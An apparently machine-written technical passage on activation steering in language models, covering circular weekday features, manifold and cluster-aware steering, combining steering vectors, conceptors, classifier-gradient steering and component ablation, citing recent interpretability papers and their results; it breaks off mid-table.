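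We could turn Monday into Thursday by adding a growing multiple of the difference between them. Halfway along this straight path, the activation is (0.05, 0.22), only 0.22 from the centre of the circle and at least 0.8 from every day, so it doesn't represent any of them. A path along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday instead. Both paths end at Thursday, so the choice between them matters only when we steer part of the way.

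A single vector for "one day later" has a worse problem, because it can move the activation backwards. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which lies outside the circle in a direction between Wednesday and Thursday. Averaging the seven steps gives zero, because they form a closed loop. MiMiC and Linear-AcT would also do nothing here, since moving every day forward by one leaves the overall distribution unchanged. A rotation by 51.4 degrees works for every day, but it must use both coordinates together.

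### Evidence for circular features

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines features that need several dimensions as those that are irreducible. A feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and dog breeds of the second, if each breed has its own direction. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other under every rotation and are usually both active.

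To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE dictionary directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and inspected each reconstruction. In GPT-2, they found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the 20th century. All three ranked in the top 28 of 1,000 groups on a score that combines the two parts of the definition. They also found circles for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B.

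They then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". They trained a linear probe to map the activation at "Monday" to a point on a circle, replaced that point with another day's, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

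But finding a circle in a model doesn't prove that the model computes with it. GPT-2 has the weekday circle but answers only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* finds that Llama-3.1 8B uses base-10 addition to answer such questions. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind and don't know whether such features are rare or their search missed them.

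### Steering along a curve

Manifold steering moves activations along a curve or surface (a manifold) fitted to a concept's values. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested it in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They used four tasks, with questions about adding days to a weekday, months to a month, steps to a letter and years to an age. To fit the curve for a task:

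1. Record the activation at the last token of each prompt, and reduce it to 64 principal components.
2. Average the activations of all prompts with the same correct answer, such as Wednesday.
3. Draw a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through these averages in order, and close it into a loop for weekdays and months.

They fitted a second curve to the model's normal output probabilities, passing through the average output for each answer. They used square roots of the probabilities so that the ordinary distance between two outputs is a meaningful measure of how much they differ. For weekdays, this curve is also a loop, because the model gives most of the remaining probability to neighbouring days.

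Distances along the two curves are closely correlated, at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations match the output curve less well, with correlations from 0.36 for ages to 0.89 for weekdays.

Wurgaft and colleagues then steered between pairs of values in 50 steps. Probability moved smoothly from one value to the next along the fitted curve, but jumped between values that aren't neighbours along the straight line. Near the midpoint of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single value of the concept. The table shows how far the outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs, added up over each path.

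| Task | Straight path | Path along the activation curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

This comparison isn't entirely fair because straight steering replaced the whole activation, while steering along the curve changed only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. Some of the difference may come from information that straight steering deleted.

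A reverse test avoids this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues started from the straight path and adjusted the activations until the model's outputs followed the normal output curve. They then measured how well the resulting path matched the activation curve, using an R² where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Straight path | Path optimised for outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 0.32 | 0.75 |
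| Letters | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The optimisation targeted only the outputs, so the match is good evidence that the bend in the activation curve matters for behaviour at this layer. The match for ages is much weaker than the others.

The method also works on surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned a word to each position on a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama long sequences of words from a random walk on the grid. They then fitted a surface to the activations. Moving along one of the surface's coordinates changed the row or the column and left the other nearly unchanged.

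In another test, a small network predicted video frames of a car in a valley. Steering straight from one position to another blurred the car and then made it jump to its destination, whereas steering along the curve moved it smoothly up the hill.

Fitting the curve requires knowing the order of the concept's values in advance. In the language tasks, the values are also the model's possible answers, so their arrangement is directly visible in the outputs. It's unclear how well this would work for a concept such as sycophancy, whose values have no obvious order. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) instead learns a curve γ for steering image generators, along with an encoder that estimates an activation's position z on it. The steering vector is

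γ(z + α) − γ(z),

where α is the steering strength. On the weekday circle, this vector changes with the starting day. If the curve is a straight line γ(z) = c + zw, the vector is αw everywhere, which is ordinary steering.

### A ring or seven clusters?

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the weekday circle is seven separate states arranged in a ring. A smooth curve through the seven weekday averages always has points between them, whether or not those points represent anything in the model.

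Steering Llama-3.1-8B around the circle at constant speed changed the output fairly smoothly at layer 28, as in the manifold steering experiments. At layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and switched quickly between days. The model's later activations were 3.7 times as sensitive to movement along the layer 2 circle between days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B but only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. Layer 28 is close to the output, so smooth changes there may mostly reflect how activations turn into word probabilities.

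The points between days could still represent time of day. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it toward Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts.

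They also steered the model on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway along the circle to the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size along a separate "late minus early" direction shifted it by one to two hours. The model therefore seems to store time of day mostly outside the weekday circle.

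Uncertainty between two days doesn't produce activations in the gaps between spokes either. For "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moves along one day's spoke and ends up about a quarter closer to the centre than when the day is certain. The straight path from Monday to Thursday in the example reduces the distance from the centre by more than three quarters, so its midpoint isn't a typical uncertain state.

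In about 33,000 excerpts of web text, activations for the same day of the week were widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from context, which shifted the activations for all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues removed this shared shift, seven distinct clusters remained.

This makes manifold steering less useful for weekdays than the smooth paths suggest. At the seven days themselves, it amounts to adding a difference of means, so someone who only wants to change Monday to Thursday doesn't need a curve. The result may not extend to continuous quantities such as the car's position, because weekdays are discrete. Low sensitivity is also only indirect evidence that a region contains natural activations, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

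### Different vectors for different clusters

Steering with a single average vector can fail when examples form clusters, even if the concept has only two values, such as toxic and non-toxic. Suppose the source examples form two equally large clusters centred at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the matching target clusters are centred at (0, 3) and (10, −1). The first source cluster should move up by 3 and the second down by 1. The average vector moves both up by 1, which is too little for the first cluster and the wrong direction for the second.

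Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, address this with a method called CHaRS:

1. Divide the source activations into K clusters with centres aᵢ, and the target activations into K clusters with centres bⱼ. The examples don't need to come in pairs.
2. Match the clusters by optimal transport, based on the squared distances between their centres. The result is a table of weights Pᵢⱼ that can split one source cluster among several target clusters.
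3. For each new activation h, average the shifts bⱼ − aᵢ, giving more weight to source clusters near h:

h → h + Σ Pᵢⱼ k(h, aᵢ)(bⱼ − aᵢ) / Σ Pᵢⱼ k(h, aᵢ), with k(h, a) = exp(−‖h − a‖² / 2σ²).

In the example, the transport step matches each source cluster with the target cluster directly above or below it. With σ = 5, an activation at the centre of the first cluster moves up by about 2.5, and one at the centre of the second moves down by about 0.5. An activation halfway between them moves up by 1, as it would with the average vector. With K = 1, the method is an ordinary mean shift.

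CHaRS treats matched clusters as having the same covariance, so it only shifts their centres. Abdullaev and colleagues also tried giving each cluster its own variance for each neuron, but this didn't help, possibly because they had too few examples per cluster.

The table compares CHaRS with Linear-AcT on toxicity, with both methods fitted layer by layer. It shows the percentage of continuations that a classifier labeled toxic.

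| Model | No steering | Linear-AcT | CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 2.93 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.80 | 1.93 | 1.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.43 | 1.80 | 1.03 |

CHaRS did better in all three models, though the difference for Gemma was about as large as the variation between runs. But perplexity on Wikipedia text was slightly higher than with Linear-AcT, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was about one point lower for Gemma and nearly the same for the other two.

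The results for image styles are more mixed. In a comparison, 44 participants preferred CHaRS to Linear-AcT 79% of the time for matching a sketch style, but only 54% of the time for a cyberpunk style. They preferred it 60% to 63% of the time for preserving the requested content. In tests on refusal, CHaRS usually beat a single vector, but the best number of clusters was hard to predict. Matching every source cluster equally with every target cluster did worse than not clustering.

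The weights in CHaRS always sum to 1, so even an activation far from every source cluster gets a full-sized shift. This could be a problem. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) show that several strong steering methods improved truthfulness but substantially reduced accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics questions, which were unlike the examples used to fit the methods.

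Their own method, COBRAS, pulls each activation toward nearby desired examples and pushes it away from nearby undesired ones. A gate weakens or disables steering when the prompt is too far from both kinds of example. Across four models, COBRAS beat earlier methods in nearly all tests and largely preserved performance on unrelated tasks. A simpler version of the gate can be added to other steering methods, including those that use a single vector.

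### When one vector is enough

Many concepts don't need these methods. In the toxicity test, Linear-AcT applied the same map to every activation and still achieved 68% to 94% of CHaRS's reduction in toxicity. *MetaSteer* (2026) also reports that concepts differ in how linear they are under steering, so it makes sense to check each one separately.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for statistics that predict when a single vector will work. They tested mean-difference vectors on 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety, in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how much the model's preference for the desired answer rose as they increased the steering strength. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

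‖μ‖² / (total variance of positive examples + total variance of negative examples),

where μ is the mean difference. Its correlation with the effect of steering was 0.76 across the six models. The average cosine similarity between μ and the differences of individual example pairs was nearly as good a predictor.

By contrast, the estimated number of dimensions those differences occupy was a poor predictor, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.39 within each model. A single vector can therefore be effective even when activations vary in many dimensions. However, these were multiple-choice tests with a desired and an undesired answer, so they didn't measure intermediate values or the quality of longer text.

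The cosine check would reveal the problem in the two-cluster example. If we pair each source activation with one from the matching target cluster, half of the differences point up and half point down, so their average cosine similarity with μ is close to 0. For "one day later", μ itself is zero.

For a concept with several values, another check is to remove the steering direction and measure how much the averages for the values still differ. If the averages lie on a line parallel to that direction, removing it eliminates all the differences between them. On the weekday circle, removing the direction from Monday to Thursday leaves half of the variance among the averages. Monday and Thursday then coincide but remain distinct from the other days. The check is uninformative when there are only two averages, because two points always lie on a line.

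*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) uses interventions to test how many directions a behaviour needs. Adding a set of directions tests whether they are sufficient to produce the behaviour, and removing them tests whether they are necessary. If removing three directions stops the behaviour but removing one does not, a single vector probably misses part of it.

It also helps to check outputs at several steering strengths, not just at full strength. Unrelated words or out-of-order values at intermediate strengths suggest that the straight path leaves the region of natural activations. A sudden switch from one value to the next is weaker evidence, since Gupta and colleagues saw such switches even along the fitted circle. If the intermediate outputs look normal, or if only the endpoint matters, a more complex method is worth the extra fitting only if it outperforms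 the single vector on new prompts.

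## Combining several steering vectors

Someone may want a model to answer in German and also keep its answers short. The usual practice is to build a steering vector for each property separately and then add both:

h → h + a·v + b·w,

where v and w are unit vectors and a and b are their strengths. The reading along w then changes by

w·(av + bw) = b + a·cos(v, w).

If *v* and *w* are unit vectors, adding *a* units along *v* changes the reading on *w* by *a* times the cosine of the angle between them. When the cosine is 0.6, adding both vectors at strength 1 raises each reading by 1.6 instead of 1. When the cosine is −0.6, each reading rises by 0.4.

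A simple correction is to choose the strengths together. To raise both readings by exactly 1 when the cosine is 0.6, we solve a + 0.6b = 1 and 0.6a + b = 1, which gives a = b = 0.625. To raise the first reading by 1 and leave the second unchanged, we set a ≈ 1.56 and b ≈ −0.94. The combined push has length 1.25, so isolating one reading requires a larger change to the activation.

The order of the steps can matter when we set readings to chosen values, though it doesn't when we add vectors. Suppose the activation starts at zero and we set the reading along v to 1, which also raises the reading along w to 0.6. Setting the reading along w to 0 then lowers the reading along v to 0.64. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) avoids this with a linear map that gives each concept its own coordinate. Each steering vector has a value of 1 in its own coordinate and 0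 in the others, so the steps can come in any order. The vectors must be linearly independent but don't have to be orthogonal.

### Why a zero cosine is not enough

If v and w are orthogonal, adding v doesn't change the projection onto w at the edited layer. But the rest of the network may not use that projection to compute the concept associated with w. In the earlier two-neuron example, h₁ = s + n and h₂ = n, so the pattern for s is (1, 0) and the pattern for n is (1, 1). These vectors are 45 degrees apart, but they can still steer s and n separately if the network computes s as h₁ − h₂ and n as h₂, because adding (1, 0) then changes only s and adding (1, 1) changes only n.

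Orthogonalising the vectors would make things worse here. Removing the component of (1, 1) along (1, 0) leaves (0, 1). Adding this vector raises n by 1 but also lowers s by 1, a side effect that the original vectors didn't have.

Later layers can also make the effects of two directions interact, even if the directions are orthogonal in every relevant sense at the edited layer. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) and the activation (h₁, h₂) starts at (0, 0). Adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) alone leaves the neuron at 0, but adding both raises it to 1.

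Rescaling has a similar effect in real transformers. Suppose an activation has length 10 and a reading of 5 along w. Adding a vector of length 10 that is orthogonal to both the activation and w leaves the reading at 5 but increases the activation's length to 14.1. When the next block rescales the activation to length 10, the reading falls to about 3.5. Strong steering can therefore weaken unrelated concepts even when the steering vector is orthogonal to their directions.

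Readings along orthogonal directions can also depend on each other in the data, as in the earlier sphere example based on Teneggi and Sulam. In that example, steering both readings to 0.9 produces an activation that never occurs naturally, although 0.9 is a normal value for either reading alone.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) define two directions as representationally independent if removing either one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged across layers.

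### How well cosines predict side effects

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested whether the cosine between two steering vectors predicts how steering one behaviour affects another. The study covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and myopia about rewards, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At each of seven depths, Raj added one vector at a time, scaled to 20% of the length of a typical activation, and measured the change in the model's probability of choosing the answer that matched another behaviour. Testing all 42 ordered pairs of behaviours at every depth in every model gave 1,176 measurements.

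The correlation between the cosine and the side effect was 0.29. When Raj ignored the signs and compared only sizes, it was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. So the cosine weakly predicts whether a second behaviour will rise or fall, but it barely predicts by how much. The side effects were small, averaging at most 3.6 percentage points at any depth, so measurement noise may hide part of the relationship.

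Many methods orthogonalise steering vectors before combining them. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, do this for personality traits because they find that naive combinations interfere with each other. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested how much orthogonality helps. They built vectors for the Big Five personality traits in two models with about 8 billion parameters, then made all five exactly orthogonal:

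D → (DDᵀ)^(−1/2) D,

where the rows of D are the original unit vectors. This treats all the vectors alike, whereas removing overlaps one at a time changes the later vectors more than the earlier ones.

They steered toward and away from one trait at a time, and a language model scored the answers on all five traits from 1 to 5. For Llama-3 8B, the table shows the difference in the target trait's score between steering toward it and away from it, and the largest such difference for any other trait.

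| Steered trait | Target, original vectors | Largest side effect, original vectors | Target, orthogonal vectors | Largest side effect, orthogonal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
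| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

Orthogonalising the vectors reduced the largest side effect only from 3.1 to 2.9 on average in one model, and from 2.6 to 2.2 in the other. It may also have made the text less fluent. For openness, fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering toward the trait and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering away from it, but the 5.0 and 3.8 come from an earlier study.

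These results are good reason not to rely on orthogonality, but they don't show that the traits are inseparable inside the model. A difference of 3 is close to the maximum of 4, so the steering was extremely strong, and first-order predictions are least reliable under strong steering. The judge could also contribute, since it may score calm, friendly text high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism whichever vector produced it.

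Nearly orthogonal vectors also affect each other's traits in a larger model. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference to the user. No two had a cosine similarity above 0.086, but steering one trait still changed others. The paper concludes that different changes to the activations lead to the same general shift in how independently the model acts.

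### More concepts than dimensions

As the first section noted, some vectors must overlap when there are more concepts than dimensions. To see why, suppose a set of nonzero vectors is mutually orthogonal and some weighted sum of them is zero. Taking the dot product of that sum with any one of the vectors leaves only that vector's term, so its weight must be zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and a space of d dimensions can contain at most d of them.

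We can also work out how much overlap this forces. Let G be the table of cosines between n unit vectors. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues sum to n, and at most d of them are nonzero. The sum of all the squared cosines equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the d eigenvalues are equal. It is therefore at least n²/d. Removing the n diagonal entries and dividing by the number of remaining entries, n(n − 1), gives

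average squared cosine ≥ (n − d) / (d(n − 1)).

For 100,000 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between two concept directions must be at least 0.015. That is too small to explain a large overlap between two particular steering vectors, which probably arises because their concepts are related or occur together in the training data. But small overlaps can add up. If 1,000 other concepts are present at strength 1, and their overlaps with a given direction have random signs, they typically shift the reading along that direction by about 0.5.

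Gao and colleagues use unavoidable overlap to explain why the same steering vector works on some prompts and fails on others. Their cylindrical representation hypothesis, from May 2026, describes what happens around a single prompt:

1. Take the difference between the prompt's original activation and an activation that leads to a fluent answer expressing the concept. This difference is the central axis of the cylinder.
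2. Write the difference as a weighted sum of concept directions, which can overlap. Since the sum lies on the axis, the sideways parts of the contributions must cancel.
3. Add a steering vector estimated from many other examples. It usually points somewhat away from this prompt's axis, which disturbs the balance between the concepts.

The target concept appears at a lower steering strength if the sideways part of the steering vector promotes it, and at a higher strength or not at all if that part promotes competing concepts. Gao and colleagues simplify this by projecting the sideways part onto a plane at right angles to the axis. Certain ranges of angles in that plane, which they call sensitive sectors, help the concept to appear.

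They argue that one can tell from the activations how far a steering vector deviates from the axis, but not whether it falls into a sensitive sector. When there are more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference in activations. In the earlier triangle of three features, for example, the vector (1, 0) could come from feature 1 rising by 1 or from features 2 and 3 both falling by 1. A push that favours feature 1 would have different effects in the two cases.

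They tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama-2 7B. Shrinking the sideways part of the steering vector raised both the strength at which the concept appeared and the strength up to which the text stayed coherent. Prompts with similar axes didn't need similar strengths for the concept to appear (the correlation was −0.03). This fits the claim that the sectors are unpredictable, but a noisy measure of when a concept appears would give the same result.

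The tests applied only one vector at a time. If the hypothesis is right, a second vector adds its own sideways push, so a vector that works alone on a given prompt could fail when combined with it. The effect would vary by prompt, and the cosine between the two vectors wouldn't predict it.

### Two studies that disagree

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as rhetorical questions, archaic language and a formal tone. They first tuned each vector separately, trying two layers and a range of strengths and looking for the strongest expression of the trait with an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100. Then they combined pairs of vectors in several ways:

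- Orthogonalised: remove the second vector's component along the first, then add both at their tuned strengths.
- Different layers: apply each vector at its own tuned layer and strength.
- Tuned mean: multiply the vectors by their tuned strengths and average them.
- Unit mean: scale both vectors to length 1, average them and apply a shared strength at a fixed layer.

The table shows the change in average trait expression, in points on a 100-point scale, compared with steering for one trait. The coherence of the combined output is in parentheses.

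| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | −28.5 (37) | −15.7 (56) |
| Different layers | −26.6 (41) | −18.9 (48) |
| Tuned mean | −29.9 (48) | −19.9 (65) |
| Unit mean, layer 16 | −40.1 (97) | −25.7 (95) |
| Unit mean, layer 20 | −20.1 (76) | −22.7 (88) |

Every method lost at least 15 points, or between a fifth and a half of the original expression. One trait also often dominated. For example, the two traits averaged 63 and 50 with the unit mean at layer 20 in Qwen. Results were worse on summaries and emails with more traits, and with four, most methods produced the traits weakly or not at all.

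Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, concluding that plain addition works if each vector has its own suitable layer and strength. One of their tests combined a vector for the output language with a vector for conciseness in four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The language vector worked best in early layers and the conciseness vector in middle layers. In Llama-3.1 8B, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 with strength 4 and the conciseness vector at layer 14 with strength 6.

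They scored the output by the harmonic mean of three measures: how often the answer was in the requested language, how relevant it was and how much shorter it became. The harmonic mean drops sharply if any one measure is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.54, compared with an ordinary average of 0.70.

On this measure, steering for language and conciseness usually did worse than asking for both in the prompt, and the results varied a lot between languages. The evidence that vectors add reliably therefore comes mainly from a different pair of attributes. Kang and colleagues suggest that language and conciseness combine less well because their vectors overlap slightly in later layers. Languages with larger overlaps tended to lose more when the second vector was added, but Kang and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The comparison is also imperfect because only the combined score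 includes conciseness. A language could lose points for answers that stayed long, even if the two vectors didn't interfere.

These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they use different baselines. Subbiah and colleagues compare a combination of two vectors with a single vector, while Kang and colleagues compare a combination with a prompt. A combination can express each trait a quarter less than a single vector does and still beat a prompt.

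Strength probably explains part of the difference too. Subbiah and colleagues often tuned a single vector close to the strength at which the text would become too incoherent, so applying two vectors at full strength produced incoherent text. Averaging the two avoids this but halves each vector's contribution. The average of n orthogonal unit vectors has length 1/√n, and each vector contributes only 1/n of its original strength, or a quarter with four traits. Weak expression with the unit mean therefore doesn't necessarily show interference. Subbiah and colleagues also suspect that the shared strength should rise with the number of traits.

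The choice of layers also matters. *ORBIT* (2026) finds that the vectors for the same pair of attributes can be nearly orthogonal at one depth and strongly opposed at another. Subbiah and colleagues considered only layers 16 and 20, while Kang and colleagues compared four layers at very different depths. But using separate layers isn't enough, since the different-layers method also lost 19 to 27 points.

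Some traits are easier to combine than others. A model can usually switch languages without changing much else about its answer, whereas two writing styles may conflict because both affect word choice. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the result of combining two traits depends on whether each is already natural for the model. In an 8-billion-parameter model, steering raised exaggeration by 42 points but lowered respectfulness by 2, probably because the model was already respectful.

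An investigator could distinguish interference from poor tuning by measuring the interaction of the two vectors with the formula from the first section, keeping the layers and strengths fixed. Repeating the test at half strength would help show whether the problem is the combination of vectors or just too much total steering.

### Combining subspaces with conceptors

Conceptors replace each concept's vector with a matrix that keeps the directions the concept uses and weakens the rest. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, build one from example activations as

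C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹,

where R is the average of hhᵀ over the examples, so it resembles a covariance matrix but includes the mean. Along a principal direction of R with average squared activation σ, the conceptor multiplies the activation by σ/(σ + α⁻²), which is always between 0 and 1. With α = 1, a direction with σ = 9 keeps 90% of its value, and one with σ = 1/9 keeps 10%. To steer, they replace the activation with a multiple of Ch or mix the two.

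Conceptors can be combined with operations similar to those of Boolean logic:

- NOT A = I − A
- A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹
- A OR B = NOT (NOT A AND NOT B)

If two conceptors have the same principal directions, these formulas apply to each direction separately. With multipliers a and b, AND gives ab/(a + b − ab). Suppose concept A mainly uses the first two of three directions, and concept B the last two:

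| Conceptor | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| A AND B | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| A OR B | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| A AND NOT B | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

AND keeps the direction that A and B share, OR keeps all three directions, and AND NOT keeps only the direction that belongs to A alone. AND therefore differs from adding two steering vectors. If two concepts share no directions, adding their vectors can still push the model toward both, but AND removes almost everything.

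To predict when AND is useful, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measure the overlap of two concepts as the average squared cosine between their ten main directions. The overlap is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones. They tested two pairs of concepts in Gemma-2 2B, with 300 multiple-choice questions per pair. Each question had one answer related to both concepts, one related only to the first, one related only to the second, and one neutral answer.

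AND raised the probability of the answer related to both concepts from 0.26 to 0.32 for political leaning and sentiment, which have an overlap of 0.19, and from 0.29 to 0.34 for views on abortion and on LGBTQ rights, which have an overlap of about 0.50. The gain was no larger for the pair with more overlap, so this is weak support for the idea that AND needs shared directions. AND NOT worked better on the second pair, raising the probability of the answer related only to abortion from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowering the probability of the answer related only to LGBTQ rights from 0.31 to 0.22.

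They didn't test the OR operation or compare these combinations with adding two vectors, so it's unclear whether conceptors are better for combining concepts. For single concepts, mixing in the conceptor's output produced degenerate text in 13% of configurations, compared with 30% for a mean difference. Replacing the activation completely steered more strongly but produced degenerate text in 38%.

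A conceptor may also be less selective than it sounds. With 200 sentences per concept, R has at most 200 directions with any activation. In the analysis of Gemma-2 2B with α = 10, the conceptor's multipliers added up to about 196, so it kept almost everything the example sentences had in common with each other or with ordinary text, and removed mostly what the examples never used. A smaller α would make it more selective.

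### Extracting a direction for the joint target

Another option is to collect examples that have both properties and build a single vector from them. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with descriptions of more than 2,100 fictional characters. A model played each character and answered a questionnaire that scored eight tendencies, such as exploring possibilities or checking logical consistency. The psychological theory behind these tendencies is controversial, so Zai and colleagues use them only as labels.

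For a single tendency, they took the difference in mean activations between the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring characters. For a joint target, they ranked characters by the sum of two scores and did the same. They then looked for the weighted sum of the two single vectors that came closest to the joint vector:

u₁₂ ≈ c₁u₁ + c₂u₂.

The remainder is the part of the joint vector that no choice of strengths could reproduce. The table shows its average length over 12 pairs, where each joint vector has length 1.

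| Model | Matching single vectors | Unrelated single vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.19 | 0.38 |

With a remainder of 0.38, only about 14% (0.38²) of the joint vector's squared length lies outside the plane of the two single vectors, because the squared lengths of perpendicular parts add. A well-weighted sum of the single vectors would have a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the joint vector. The fit varies between pairs, and in Llama the remainder ranged from 0.24 to 0.65.

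The remainder may come from noise or other differences between the groups, rather than from the combination of the two properties. Each average covers only ten characters, so estimates of the same direction from different sets of characters would also differ somewhat. The groups could also differ in the other six tendencies, which would add the directions for those tendencies to the joint vector. Comparing joint vectors from separate sets of characters would show how much of the remainder is noise.

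Zai and colleagues steered with a joint vector for only one pair of traits, in Llama. It changed both scores, but they didn't compare it with a sum of the single vectors. Each combination also needs its own joint vector and new examples, so covering every pair of eight traits would take 28 vectors.

### Following the gradient of a classifier

K-Steering, which Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Linear Steering*, avoids building a vector for every combination. It trains one nonlinear classifier to recognise several behaviours from activations. To steer, it forms a score S that rewards the desired behaviours and penalises the unwanted ones, then moves the activation along the gradient:

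h → h + η∇S(h),

where η is the step size. Because the classifier is nonlinear, the gradient can be different for each activation.

For example, suppose h₁ and h₂ measure two behaviours and the combined score is h₂ − ReLU(h₂ − h₁). This equals the smaller of h₁ and h₂, so it is high only if both behaviours are present. At (h₁, h₂) = (3, 1), the gradient is (0, 1) and steering strengthens only the second behaviour, while at (1, 3) the gradient is (1, 0) and steering strengthens only the first. Adding two fixed vectors would push both behaviours every time, including the one already strong.

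The gradient points in the direction that raises the classifier's score fastest, and the main risk is that another direction may change the behaviour more. If the classifier is linear, K-Steering amounts to adding the filter, and Sadeghi and Becker's results are evidence against doing that. A nonlinear classifier can have the same weakness, which its own score would not reveal. Oozeer and colleagues therefore also used language models to judge the text, and they report that K-Steering controlled several behaviours more accurately than their baselines in three families of models.

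## Removing components one at a time or together

Before steering or editing a behaviour, researchers often want to know which parts of the network produce it. They remove a neuron, an attention head (a part that moves information between token positions) or a whole layer, and measure how much the output changes. Repeating this for every component gives each one a score. These scores can be treated as shares that add up to the whole behaviour only if the components don't interact, and in language models many of them do.

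### Single ablation and its gradient approximation

An ablation replaces a component's output a with another value a′. Besides zero and the average, researchers use the component's output on a different text, which is known as resample ablation. The score is the change in a measured output g, such as the logit of the correct answer:

g(a) − g(a′).

With n components, this takes n + 1 runs of the network. Attribution patching is much faster because it approximates all the scores at once by a first-order Taylor expansion:

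g(a) − g(a′) ≈ ∇g(a)·(a − a′).

A single backward pass computes the gradient for every component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses a variant called EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the original input and a corrupted one, a prompt with a small change that alters the correct answer, such as a different name. Both versions give each component one number, so neither can show whether two components interact.

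### Two gates

Suppose components a and b each equal 1 in the intact network and 0 after removal, and let g measure the behaviour. If either component is enough for the behaviour, they form an OR gate, with g = a + b − ab. If the behaviour needs both, they form an AND gate, with g = ab. If each contributes half, they form an additive gate, with g = (a + b)/2.

Researchers can also run the test in reverse. They start from the corrupted run, where both components are 0, and restore one of them to its original value.

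| Test | OR | AND | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing either one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
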